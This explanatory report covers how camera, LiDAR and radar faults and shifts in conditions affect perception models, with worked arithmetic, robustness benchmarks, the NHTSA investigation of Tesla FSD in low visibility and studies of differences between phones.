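An older experiment covers many more faults. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each part of a camera can fail and simulated 130 variants of these failures on street photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. They tested six car detectors, four that used a single camera and two that used a stereo pair with the fault in only one camera.

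The table shows three of the detectors, scored by average precision (AP) for cars, out of 100. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. 2D scores are for boxes drawn on the image, and 3D scores are for boxes placed in space.

| Simulated fault | FastBox, 2D | ResNet50, 2D | Disp R-CNN (stereo), 2D | Disp R-CNN (stereo), 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 88 | 90 | 58 |
| Scratched or broken lens, average of 16 patterns | 83 | 82 | 89 | 56 |
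| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | 86 | 86 | 90 | 57 |
| Raindrops on the lens, average of 5 patterns | 71 | 67 | 84 | 48 |
| Weaker colour fringes | 23 | 56 | 80 | 2 |
| Stronger colour fringes with blur | 1 | 7 | 38 | 9 |
| No demosaicing | 0 | 0 | 89 | 43 |

All six detectors tolerated banding (faint parallel lines) and up to 500 dead pixels. The largest drop in score from either was from 88 to 84. Most scratches and dirt also did little harm, but the worst scratch pattern reduced ResNet50's score to 60, and the worst raindrops reduced it to 21.

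Faults in colour did far more damage. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a missing colour filter, the four single-camera detectors fell below 10. Skipping demosaicing reduced the same four to zero, but these zeros may partly reflect image size. The simulated image was twice as wide and twice as high as the original, and Ceccarelli and Secci say this is why some detectors could not process it. Age is also unlikely to make an ISP stop demosaicing.

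In the same study, a trained program steered a car through a simulated town using one camera and the car's speed. It made 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults, about 80 hours of driving. The car collided four times with clean images, five times with one dead pixel and six times with banding. Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens gave the worst results. The car still finished some trips on straight roads with a completely black image, because nothing was in its way. Most collisions happened in turns.

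A detection score can therefore be a poor guide to safety. On average, the detectors performed well with broken lenses, but the one broken-lens pattern in the driving test was among the worst faults. The driving test also used much smaller images, at 384 by 160 pixels, so 200 dead pixels amounted to about one pixel in 300, compared with one hot pixel in 50,000 in the earlier estimate for a three-year-old phone. The paper describes the driving program as robust to dead pixels but also cites its collisions with 200 dead pixels as a sign that small visual changes matter.

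### Newer tests

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) set a standard for testing object detectors on damaged images, with 15 kinds of damage at five severities. Under its rules, developers may not train on these kinds of damage, so that the score reflects how a model handles damage it wasn't trained on.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to LiDAR and 3D detection. It tested 24 models on 27 faults at five severities. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses this test. On nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras per car, a camera-only detector called BEVFormer scored 41.7 on clean data. Averaged over the five severities, its score fell to 15.0 with random noise, 19.8 with motion blur and 5.7 with snow.

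Several of the LiDAR faults resemble the forms of wear described earlier. CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, scored 59.3 on clean data and 58.6 with some of the points removed. A fading laser may do more harm than this, because it would lose distant and dark objects first. Narrowing the field of view reduced the score to 20.8, partly because no detector can find objects outside that field.

Small errors in the estimate of the car's own movement did even more harm, reducing CenterPoint's score to 11.0. The car moves while the LiDAR scans, so software uses this estimate to correct the positions of the points. Drifting motion sensors could cause similar errors, although the test used random errors rather than a steady drift.

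Dong and colleagues conclude that camera-only models are much more vulnerable than models with LiDAR. Their results support this for the faults they chose, but camera and LiDAR fault severities have no common unit. Camera noise changes brightness and LiDAR noise changes position, so "level 3" noise isn't equivalent across the two sensors.

The choice of scale can reverse a result. The preprint *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) tested the YOLOv8 detector with 12 simulated camera faults, increasing each from zero to its maximum. Fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, image compression and a partly covered lens each reduced mAP by at least 20%. Poor focus, glare, dark corners, sensor noise and wrong exposure never reduced it by that much.

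Aher's results for noise and focus seem to contradict the earlier studies. BEVFormer lost 64% of its score to noise, and none of Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors stayed above 60 with a blur 10 pixels wide. The tasks differ, since BEVFormer places objects in space and YOLOv8 only draws boxes on the image. Aher's maximum noise may also be weaker, and a claim that detectors tolerate noise means little without the amount.

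The results are more regular within a single scale. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four more recent detectors all lost accuracy steadily as the simulated damage increased. Aher did not include dead pixels, lens misalignment or long-term ageing, so his results apply more to bad weather and dirt than to old cameras.

### Why a faint change can do more harm than a scratch

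A scratch is easy to see but leaves most of the image unchanged. If a car covers thousands of pixels, its wheels, windows and outline are still visible on either side of the scratch. Colour fringes are fainter, but they affect edges all over the image, and detectors rely heavily on edges.

A slight change to every pixel can affect a neural network more than a large change to a few pixels. As a simplified example, suppose one unit in the network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. A scratch that changes 100 pixels by 100 brightness levels can shift the sum by at most 10,000. Changing every pixel by only 2 levels can shift it by up to 20,000, though a person would hardly notice. Random changes mostly cancel out, but those in a regular pattern may match the signs of the weights and add up.

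The stereo detector in the table above is an extreme example. With the weaker colour fringes in one of its two cameras, its 2D score fell only from 90 to 80, but its 3D score fell from 58 to 2. It could still find cars in the image but could no longer place them accurately in space. This is probably because stereo systems calculate distance from small differences in position between the two images, and the fringes moved edges in only one of them. Ageing might cause a milder change of this kind, since the focus of the six cameras in the thermal test moved from red towards blue.

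The training data matters too. PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, lost 54% of its score in simulated rain on KITTI but nothing on nuScenes. Dong and colleagues think this is because nuScenes includes bad weather, so models trained on it have already learned to handle such conditions. The datasets also use different sensors and scoring rules, which may explain part of the gap. But unfamiliarity alone is not enough to cause a large loss. Black dots were presumably rare in KITTI's training images too, yet the detectors' scores fell little because the dots affected so little of each image.

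Most simulated blur is also simpler than the blur from a real lens. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) replaces the usual round blur with blur shapes calculated from optics, which vary with colour, and matches each to a round blur of similar strength. Image classifiers differed in how well they handled these shapes, so a good score on round blur doesn't guarantee a good score with a real lens. LensCorruptions, a benchmark from *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), uses the prescriptions of 100 real lenses, which describe each lens as designed, without wear.

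### A camera turned by half a degree

A camera that turns sideways causes the same kind of error as the twisted radar mount described earlier. If it turns by an angle θ and the software doesn't correct for it, an object at distance d appears to be displaced by

x = d × tan θ

At 100 metres, an angular error of half a degree shifts a car's apparent position sideways by 100 × 0.00873 ≈ 0.87 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres free on each side, so at that distance it would seem to be just crossing the lane marking.

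Many detection tests would miss this error. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a half-degree change in the camera's aim moves objects near the centre by about 15 pixels. A car in the image still looks the same, and the detector draws an equally good box around it, so the 2D score hardly changes. The error appears only when software converts the box into a position on the road.

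A 3D score can reveal the error, depending on how it compares predicted and true boxes. KITTI counts a car as detected only if the two boxes overlap by at least 70%, where overlap is their shared volume divided by their combined volume. For two boxes of width w that differ only by a sideways shift x, the overlap is (w − x)/(w + x). With w = 1.8 metres, it falls below 70% once x exceeds 0.32 metres. A half-degree turn of the sensor causes a shift that large at about 36 metres, so beyond that distance KITTI would count even an otherwise perfect detection as wrong. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground, which can be more forgiving.

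This difference may help explain an odd result from Dong and colleagues, who added random errors to the alignment between camera and LiDAR. One detector that combines both sensors lost half its score on KITTI, while another lost almost nothing on nuScenes. Software that follows a car over many frames can average out random errors, but not the error from a slipped mount, which shifts every frame in the same direction. Such errors can build up quickly. The sensors used to record ONCE, another driving dataset, needed recalibration almost every day, according to Dong and colleagues.

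### What changes on a phone?

Face unlock makes a single decision instead of drawing many boxes, so the driving results do not apply directly to phones. The effect of a hazy lens depends on how close the owner's match scores are to the threshold. Suppose those scores average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the phone unlocks at 0.70. If the scores follow a bell curve, the phone rejects the owner about 2% of the time. If haze lowers the average to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays the same, it rejects the owner about 16% of the time.

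Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would bring rejections back to 2% but would also weaken security. If strangers score 0.50 on average with the same spread, and the haze doesn't change their scores, the chance of accepting a stranger rises from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 740. These numbers are invented, but any matching system with a threshold has the same trade-off.

For speech recognition, the ratio of the voice to the noise matters more than loudness. Suppose that on a busy street the voice has a power of 1,000 units, the traffic 100 and the microphone's own electrical noise 1. If the microphone loses 3 decibels of sensitivity, the voice and the traffic both halve in power while the electrical noise stays the same, and the ratio falls only from 9.9 to 9.8. For a whisper in a quiet room, with a voice power of 10, background noise of 0.1 and the same electrical noise, the same loss of sensitivity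 cuts the ratio from 9.1 to 4.8. A test in a noisy place could therefore miss a worn microphone.

### What happens to confidence?

A detector's confidence usually falls as its input gets worse, but it may fall too late to be a useful warning. In Aher's test, YOLOv8's average confidence followed its mAP closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but gave no warning before mAP had dropped by 20%. According to Aher, confidence falls only after the evidence for an object in the image has weakened.

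Averaging confidence scores can hide the problem further. Suppose a detector finds five nearby pedestrians with a confidence of 0.90 each and five distant ones with 0.55 each. Dirt on the lens then lowers these values to 0.80 and 0.45. If the software discards detections below 0.5, it now misses the five distant pedestrians, but the average confidence of the detections it reports rises from 0.725 to 0.80.

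If mud covers the whole lens, the detector may return no boxes, which is also the correct output for an empty road. That output includes no confidence value to check, because the detector gives one only for each object it finds.

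## What do crashes in poor visibility show about cameras, radar and LiDAR?

Glare, fog and dust can hide objects from a camera even when its lens is clean. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's software detects such conditions in time to warn the driver.

The software is Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It detects the road ahead with cameras alone. Tesla's older cars also used radar, so the investigation has revived a dispute over whether cameras are enough.

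### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. In the fatal crash, in November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the website CarComplaints.

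On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. Seven crashes came to light through the media or the crash reports that manufacturers must file, two through Tesla, and none through owners' complaints.

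When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras no longer show the road well enough and to warn the driver in time to take over. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

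At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, a driver needs a warning at least about 109 metres from a stationary car, or 3.6 seconds before impact, to avoid hitting it. This assumes that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 45 metres, and then brakes at 7 m/s², stopping in another 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres. A driver who has been looking elsewhere would need more time.

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, even an attentive driver couldn't see the stationary car from 109 metres away. A warning inside the fog bank may be too late unless the car has already slowed down. Tesla seems to be working on this too. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes from November 2026, which list improved speed handling in bad weather but include no measurements.

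### Why did the update not cover all nine crashes?

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those three crashes might still have happened, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts.

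NHTSA doesn't explain why the update would have made no difference in the other six. The software may still have classified those images as usable, or it may have recognised the problem too late. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks for data that could help tell these explanations apart. It asks how many training and test images showed fog, glare or airborne dust, which threshold triggers an alert, and how long after the view is first obstructed the alert appears.

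According to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla also stated in April 2025 that a separate remedy, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the model uses the image sensor's raw values rather than the ISP's processed image, but NHTSA is still asking for a technical description.

Raw values could well help, because an ISP can compress bright areas until a car in front of a low sun disappears. They can't help where the light has filled the sensor's cells. A cell with a maximum value of 4,095 records 4,095 for any brighter light, whether or not a car is in that direction. A shorter exposure avoids this but makes the rest of the scene darker and noisier. "Eliminates" is therefore a strong claim, and Tesla would have to support it with tests in direct sun.

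### What NHTSA alleges and what it has established

NHTSA suspects that degradation detection fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. It has not alleged that a car is defective because it lacks radar. It has established that the design uses only cameras, the history of the update, and that the system failed to give timely alerts in the crashes it reviewed, but it has not concluded that these facts amount to a safety defect.

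The July letter contains 24 requests, and Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. Outsiders may learn little from Tesla's answers, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction when Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* appeared.

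One of the eight delayed answers concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA already has the document and considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. It now wants the emails, tests and data behind the document. According to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us*, the contents are not public, and the title could be literal, ironic or about one technical scenario. The title alone does not prove that Tesla thought removing radar was a mistake.

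NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to miss. The alert's effect also depends partly on what drivers expect of the system. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD can operate in all conditions. Drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene, according to the letter.

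A year earlier, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had questioned a function that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD (Topka, 2025). But an alert driver is the system's only fallback when the cameras fail.

Nine crashes are little evidence of how often FSD fails in fog. Spread over 3.2 million cars, they amount to one crash per 356,000 cars, but many of those cars may never have used FSD in poor visibility. A useful measure would be crashes per mile driven with FSD in such conditions, compared with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would supply part of the data.

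The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and the regulator believes this could have caused under-reporting. Senator Markey's office adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the count.

### Does radar add information or noise?

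Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk defending the camera-only design by saying that cameras became so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. It also quotes his argument that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Another argument against radar is that if it detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to decide which to trust, and a wrong choice may be dangerous. The Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026) attributes this view to Musk in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a weak source for his words.

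Whether radar adds noise depends on how the software uses it. Suppose a camera estimates the sideways position of the car ahead with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and a radar estimates it with a typical error of 0.9 metres. If the errors are independent and the software takes a plain average, the combined error is √(0.3² + 0.9²)/2 ≈ 0.47 metres, worse than the camera's alone. If it weights each estimate by one over its squared error, the camera gets 90% of the weight and the radar 10%, and the error falls to 0.28 metres. With correct weights, even a poor second sensor doesn't make the estimate worse on average. Musk's claim could be true of the system Tesla had in 2021, but it isn't true of radar in general.

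Critics of the camera-only design argue that sensors that rely on different physics fail in different conditions. Most car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss because a fog droplet is typically only about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Fog strongly scatters visible light, whose wavelength is much shorter than the width of a droplet. Radar also emits its own signal, so a low sun doesn't blind it.

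Fog affects LiDAR more than Jalopnik suggests when it also claims that low visibility has little effect on this sensor. LiDAR uses light, which has to cross the fog twice, and in the earlier example only 2% of the usual return came back from a wall 50 metres away. Light from the wall crosses the fog only once to reach a camera, so the image keeps about 14% of the wall's contrast. These percentages aren't enough to determine which sensor detects the wall first, because that also depends on the noise in each, but they do show that adding LiDAR to a camera protects less against fog than adding radar.

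Radar signals can bounce off barriers and create false objects, and simple car radars are poor at separating objects in different directions. At 100 metres, a radar with a resolution of four degrees can't separate objects less than about 7 metres apart across the road, which is the width of two lanes. It may therefore not distinguish a stopped car from a sign beside the road. With a resolution of one degree, that distance shrinks to 1.7 metres.

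High-resolution radar would therefore weaken the case for removing radar. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the website Electrek, attributes a private message to Musk in which he said that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, though he thought no suitable radar existed at the time. It also mentions earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned him about rain and sun blinding the cameras. Both claims are second-hand, and neither appears in NHTSA's documents.

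The nine crashes can't settle the dispute because FSD used only cameras in all of them. Driving cars with and without radar past the same obstacles in the same fog would give better evidence. The crashes still weaken the argument that cameras should be enough because people drive by sight. People also see badly in fog, but they usually notice it and can slow down, which is what FSD's degradation detection was supposed to make possible.

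### The investigation of unexpected braking

Another NHTSA investigation might seem to support Tesla's side. In 2022 the regulator began investigating reports of braking for no apparent reason among 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed the case on 2 July 2026 because the danger to drivers appeared low and incidents had fallen substantially. It had 300 reports when it opened the case, but received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022.

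The fall in reports is only indirect evidence about radar, because Reuters doesn't mention radar and the figures don't separate cars with it from cars without it. Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing radar from both models, so the fall seems to show that a camera-based car can brake unexpectedly less often after a software change. But some owners may also have stopped reporting a fault they had got used to.

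The closure does matter for the trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles, which also affects degradation detection. NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether missed detections became more common. Fewer complaints about braking would be poor evidence of safety if the same change made the car less likely to brake for a pedestrian.

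A car that stops without reason can be dangerous too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a false detection, a different fault or the driver stopped the cars.

### How does a car combine its sensors?

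Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their lists of objects. In early fusion, the software combines the sensors' data first and runs one detector on the result. For example, it might attach the colour of the matching image pixel to each LiDAR point. Many systems fall between the two and combine features that separate networks have extracted.

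Early fusion preserves weak evidence that late fusion may discard. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the image regions a car checks, and the camera and LiDAR detectors each give a well-calibrated confidence of 0.4 for one region. If each detector discards results below 0.5, late fusion receives nothing. But a confidence of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, which is six times the starting odds of 1 to 9. If the two detectors' evidence is independent, the combined odds are 6 × 6 × 1/9 = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Late fusion can reach the same answer if it keeps the weak scores, but only early fusion can use details that neither detector has turned into a score.

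But early fusion depends more on sensor calibration than late fusion does. If a camera has shifted by half a degree, the LiDAR points get colours from the wrong objects. One bad sensor can also spoil the shared data. Late fusion makes it easier to ignore one sensor's list of detected objects and use the other's.

For measurements such as distance, a common rule is the weighted average from the radar example:

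d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two sensors' estimates and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose a car is 50 metres ahead, and the camera normally has an error of 2 metres and the radar of 1 metre. The camera then gets 20% of the weight. If glare pushes the camera's estimate to 80 metres and the radar still measures 50, the fused estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 metres. If the software recognises the glare and raises the camera's assumed error to 30 metres, the camera's weight drops to about 0.1% and the fused estimate returns to 50 metres.

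Even with a second sensor, the software therefore still has to detect degradation, because it has to estimate how reliable each sensor currently is. The second sensor does make degradation easier to notice. Here the two estimates differ by 30 metres, when a typical difference would be √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 metres.

With only two sensors, such a conflict shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. The argument against radar rests on this ambiguity, which is a real difficulty. But removing the radar doesn't correct the camera's error, and it takes away the warning. If the car can't resolve the conflict, it can at least slow down and alert the driver, though some of these alarms will be false.

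A third sensor allows a majority vote, which works as long as most of the sensors are working well. If fog hides a stopped car from both the camera and the LiDAR, a simple vote would overrule the radar, the only sensor that detected it. Neural networks that fuse sensor data instead learn from training data how much to rely on each sensor. If all of that data came from sensors that were working well, the network has had no examples of when to rely less on one of them.

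### Two sensors with one cause of failure

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 1% of encounters, and the car brakes if either detects the pedestrian. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, encounters.

Now suppose heavy snow falls during 1% of encounters. In snow each sensor misses 60% of pedestrians, and otherwise only 0.4%. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1%, since 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.004 ≈ 0.01. But the chance that both miss is now

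0.01 × 0.6² + 0.99 × 0.004² ≈ 0.0036

or about 1 in 280. That is 36 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the snow. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one still misses 1%.

If the car has a radar in place of the LiDAR, and the radar misses 1% of pedestrians whatever the weather, the chance that both sensors miss goes back to 1 in 10,000. The radar is no better than the LiDAR on average, but it helps more because it tends to fail at different times from the camera. This is the best argument for combining sensors that work on different physical principles, though a real radar may miss far more than 1% of pedestrians because they reflect its signal weakly.

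Sensors that share a power supply can also fail together, even if they have nothing else in common. If the supply is down in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, both sensors fail at least that often, which is ten times the rate for independent failures. Replacing the LiDAR with a radar doesn't help if the radar uses the same supply. A loss of power is easy to detect because the data stops, whereas in snow the sensors keep sending images and points that may look normal.

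### FADE: deliberate faults in a fused system

The arithmetic above assumes miss rates, but a missed object doesn't always lead to an accident. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a method that adds faults to camera and LiDAR data and records how the car then drives. The researchers tested it on Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that mainly uses late fusion of the two sensors.

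FADE has 16 types of camera fault and eight types of LiDAR fault. Some come from damage or wear, such as a cracked lens or a laser that has weakened with age. Others come from the surroundings, such as mist, mud or interference from another car's LiDAR. For a pixel behind a raindrop, for example, the simulated brightness is

t × I + (1 − t) × N

where I is the original brightness, t is the drop's transparency and N is random noise. A pixel with a brightness of 200 behind a drop with a transparency of 0.7 becomes 143 if the noise is 10.

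Tian and colleagues mostly tested one fault at a time because they consider simultaneous but unrelated faults rare. They combined two faults only when the same conditions could cause both. For instance, a strong light can overexpose the camera and also reduce the LiDAR's range and number of points. These faults are linked, as in the snow example, and a test that damaged only one sensor at a time would miss the link.

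For each fault, Tian and colleagues generated 100 traffic scenarios on motorways, city streets and junctions. The simulated car drove each scenario once without the fault and then with different versions of it. They counted a safety violation only if the car had completed the fault-free run without one, which largely rules out causes other than the fault. In the older driving test by Ceccarelli and Secci, the car collided four times even with clean images, so individual collisions in the faulty runs could have had other causes.

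A search program then looked for the most harmful settings of each fault. In each round, it kept the settings that most reduced the estimated time to a collision or moved the car furthest from its fault-free path. It then combined these settings and changed them slightly. The search stopped when the best settings had not changed for three rounds. The team repeated each experiment ten times because the search involves chance.

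The search found sensor faults that made Apollo violate safety rules even though it had two kinds of sensor. The team then tested the faults on a real Apollo test car with a 32-beam LiDAR and a high-definition camera, and reproduced more than 60% of the simulated violations. This is good evidence that fusion doesn't protect a car from every fault, and that many of the simulated problems can occur on a road.

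The search doesn't show how often these violations would occur, because it looks for the worst settings on purpose, and a real lens may never crack or fog in that way. The violations also include blocking other traffic and failing to reach the destination, so a car that stops safely because its sensors have failed can be charged with a violation, as can one that hits a pedestrian. Stopping may be the right decision in fog.

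## What happens when conditions of use differ from the training data?

Fog can lower a model's score even when its sensor works perfectly. Suppose a car's detector is right on 95% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones. If q is the share of foggy frames, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q = 0.95 − 0.35q

The detector scores 91.5% with 10% fog and 81% with 40% fog. The camera and the model are the same in both cases, but an engineer who saw only the scores might suspect a worn camera. A score can drop in the same way when a model is used on another phone, in another country or by another person.

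### The same scene on a different phone

Two phones side by side record different pixels from the same scene because their lenses, image sensors and ISPs differ. *Beyond Calibration*, a 2025 paper on matching raw images between cameras, attributes significant differences between finished photographs to the ISPs, which correct colours in different ways.

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and used each to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. A small image classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures, it labelled at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other's incorrectly.

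Such disagreements may not show up in accuracy figures, because two phones can make similar numbers of errors on different pictures. Suppose each phone gets 60 of 100 pictures right, and 52 of those are the same for both. Each phone then gets 8 right that the other gets wrong, so the result depends on the phone for 16 pictures.

To find the cause, the team ran the classifier on the same stored files on five phones. Only 0.64% of results differed, apparently because some phones decode JPEG files differently. Saving the same raw photographs in four file formats changed 9.66% of results from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Converting them with two image programs, which stood in for two image signal processors, changed 14.11%. So image processing seems to affect the results far more than the processor that runs the model.

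Some of the disagreement is noise. One phone photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart and without moving, and the classifier labeled the bottle a bubble in the first photo but not the second. The classifier had low confidence on most of the pictures with conflicting results, so a small change in the pixels was enough to change its label.

The phones in that experiment are now old, but newer work on other tasks also finds large differences. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026) presents a model that improves still frames from the short clips some phones record around a photograph. The researchers trained it on images from OPPO phones and tested it on iPhone images. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

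PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the maximum brightness and MSE is the mean squared error against a reference image. The model scored 20.63 decibels on the iPhone images, and 25.43 after further training on just 60 of them. A gain of 4.8 decibels means that the squared error fell to about a third. According to the paper, phone makers commonly train a separate model for each device. An app developer whose users own thousands of phone models can hardly do the same.

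A change of phone can also make a model err consistently in one direction. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) trained a model to estimate the cloudiness of water from Samsung photographs, then tested it on Huawei ones. Its estimates were off by 6.5 units on average, nearly all of which came from a consistent underestimate of 6.4 units. Yet it was right 98% of the time about whether the water exceeded a limit of 5 units, so a developer who tested only that yes-or-no answer would hardly notice the error.

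A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) tested medical AI, built on a large pretrained model, that looks for disease in photographs of the retina. Changing the camera hardly reduced performance on some tasks but substantially reduced it on others. Differences in image quality may explain part of this.

Test data can also lag behind the phones people own. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors of AI-generated images on a million real smartphone photographs. For phones released between 2010 and 2020, detectors that rely on fine image detail were less likely to label a photograph fake the newer the phone was. But only about 0.03% of the photographs came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the trend may not continue on current phones.

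### Motion sensors on different devices

Phones also differ in how they measure movement. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015) tested how well 36 phones and watches, covering 13 models, recognised what nine users were doing. Differences between the devices significantly reduced accuracy, and the loss varied with the device and the recognition method.

A model can make errors even when the sensor works properly. *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018) points out that a busy processor can make a phone's sampling rate fluctuate. If a model is designed for 100 readings per second and examines 200 at a time, each set should cover two seconds. If a busy phone takes only 80 readings per second, 200 readings cover 2.5 seconds. Someone walking at two steps per second takes five steps in that time, but the model processes them as if they took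 two seconds. The walk then appears 25% faster and may resemble a jog.

### When an update changes the camera

An update to the image signal processor (ISP) can have much the same effect as switching to a new phone, and it can reach every phone of one model within days. Sensor ageing is slower and affects each device differently.

Cidon and colleagues did not test an update, but their comparison of two image programs gives an idea of what one could do. The classifier scored 49.96% on photographs converted with Adobe Photoshop and 54.75% on the same photographs converted with ImageMagick. Imagine an update that switched a phone from Photoshop's processing to ImageMagick's. Let a be the percentage of photographs that the classifier newly gets right and b the percentage that it newly gets wrong. Then

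a − b = 4.79 and a + b = 14.11

so a is about 9.5 and b about 4.7. The update would raise the average score by nearly five points, yet about one in eleven photographs that the classifier used to get right would now be wrong. Two versions of one manufacturer's ISP probably differ less than these two programs do, so a real update may break fewer. Still, a higher average after an update doesn't mean that every user is better off.

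An update can also change how the camera takes the picture. Baek and Han (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, chose camera settings to suit the model instead of the human eye and significantly improved its accuracy. Changing the settings to suit people could likewise make a model less accurate. For example, people may like an update that brightens night photographs with a longer exposure, but the longer exposure also makes a moving face more blurred.

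### New surroundings for the same device

A model can also fail in a new place even if its sensor has not changed. Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2023), in *Addressing Gap Between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, used an accelerometer to recognise abnormal vibrations in a cooling fan. They trained models in a quiet office and tested them beside a ventilation fan. Models that could not learn there no longer recognised the cooling fan's normal running at 2,500 revolutions per minute. The accelerometer was still accurate, but it was now measuring vibrations from both fans.

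How a person carries a phone matters for a similar reason. When a phone is upright and still, gravity adds 9.81 m/s² to the reading along its long axis. If the phone leans by 30 degrees in a loose pocket, that axis reads 8.5 m/s² and another reads 4.9 m/s². A model trained on phones in tight pockets may misclassify the lean as a change in posture. Software can avoid this by using only the total acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), which doesn't depend on the phone's orientation. But the total omits the direction of movement, which may be needed to distinguish climbing stairs from walking.

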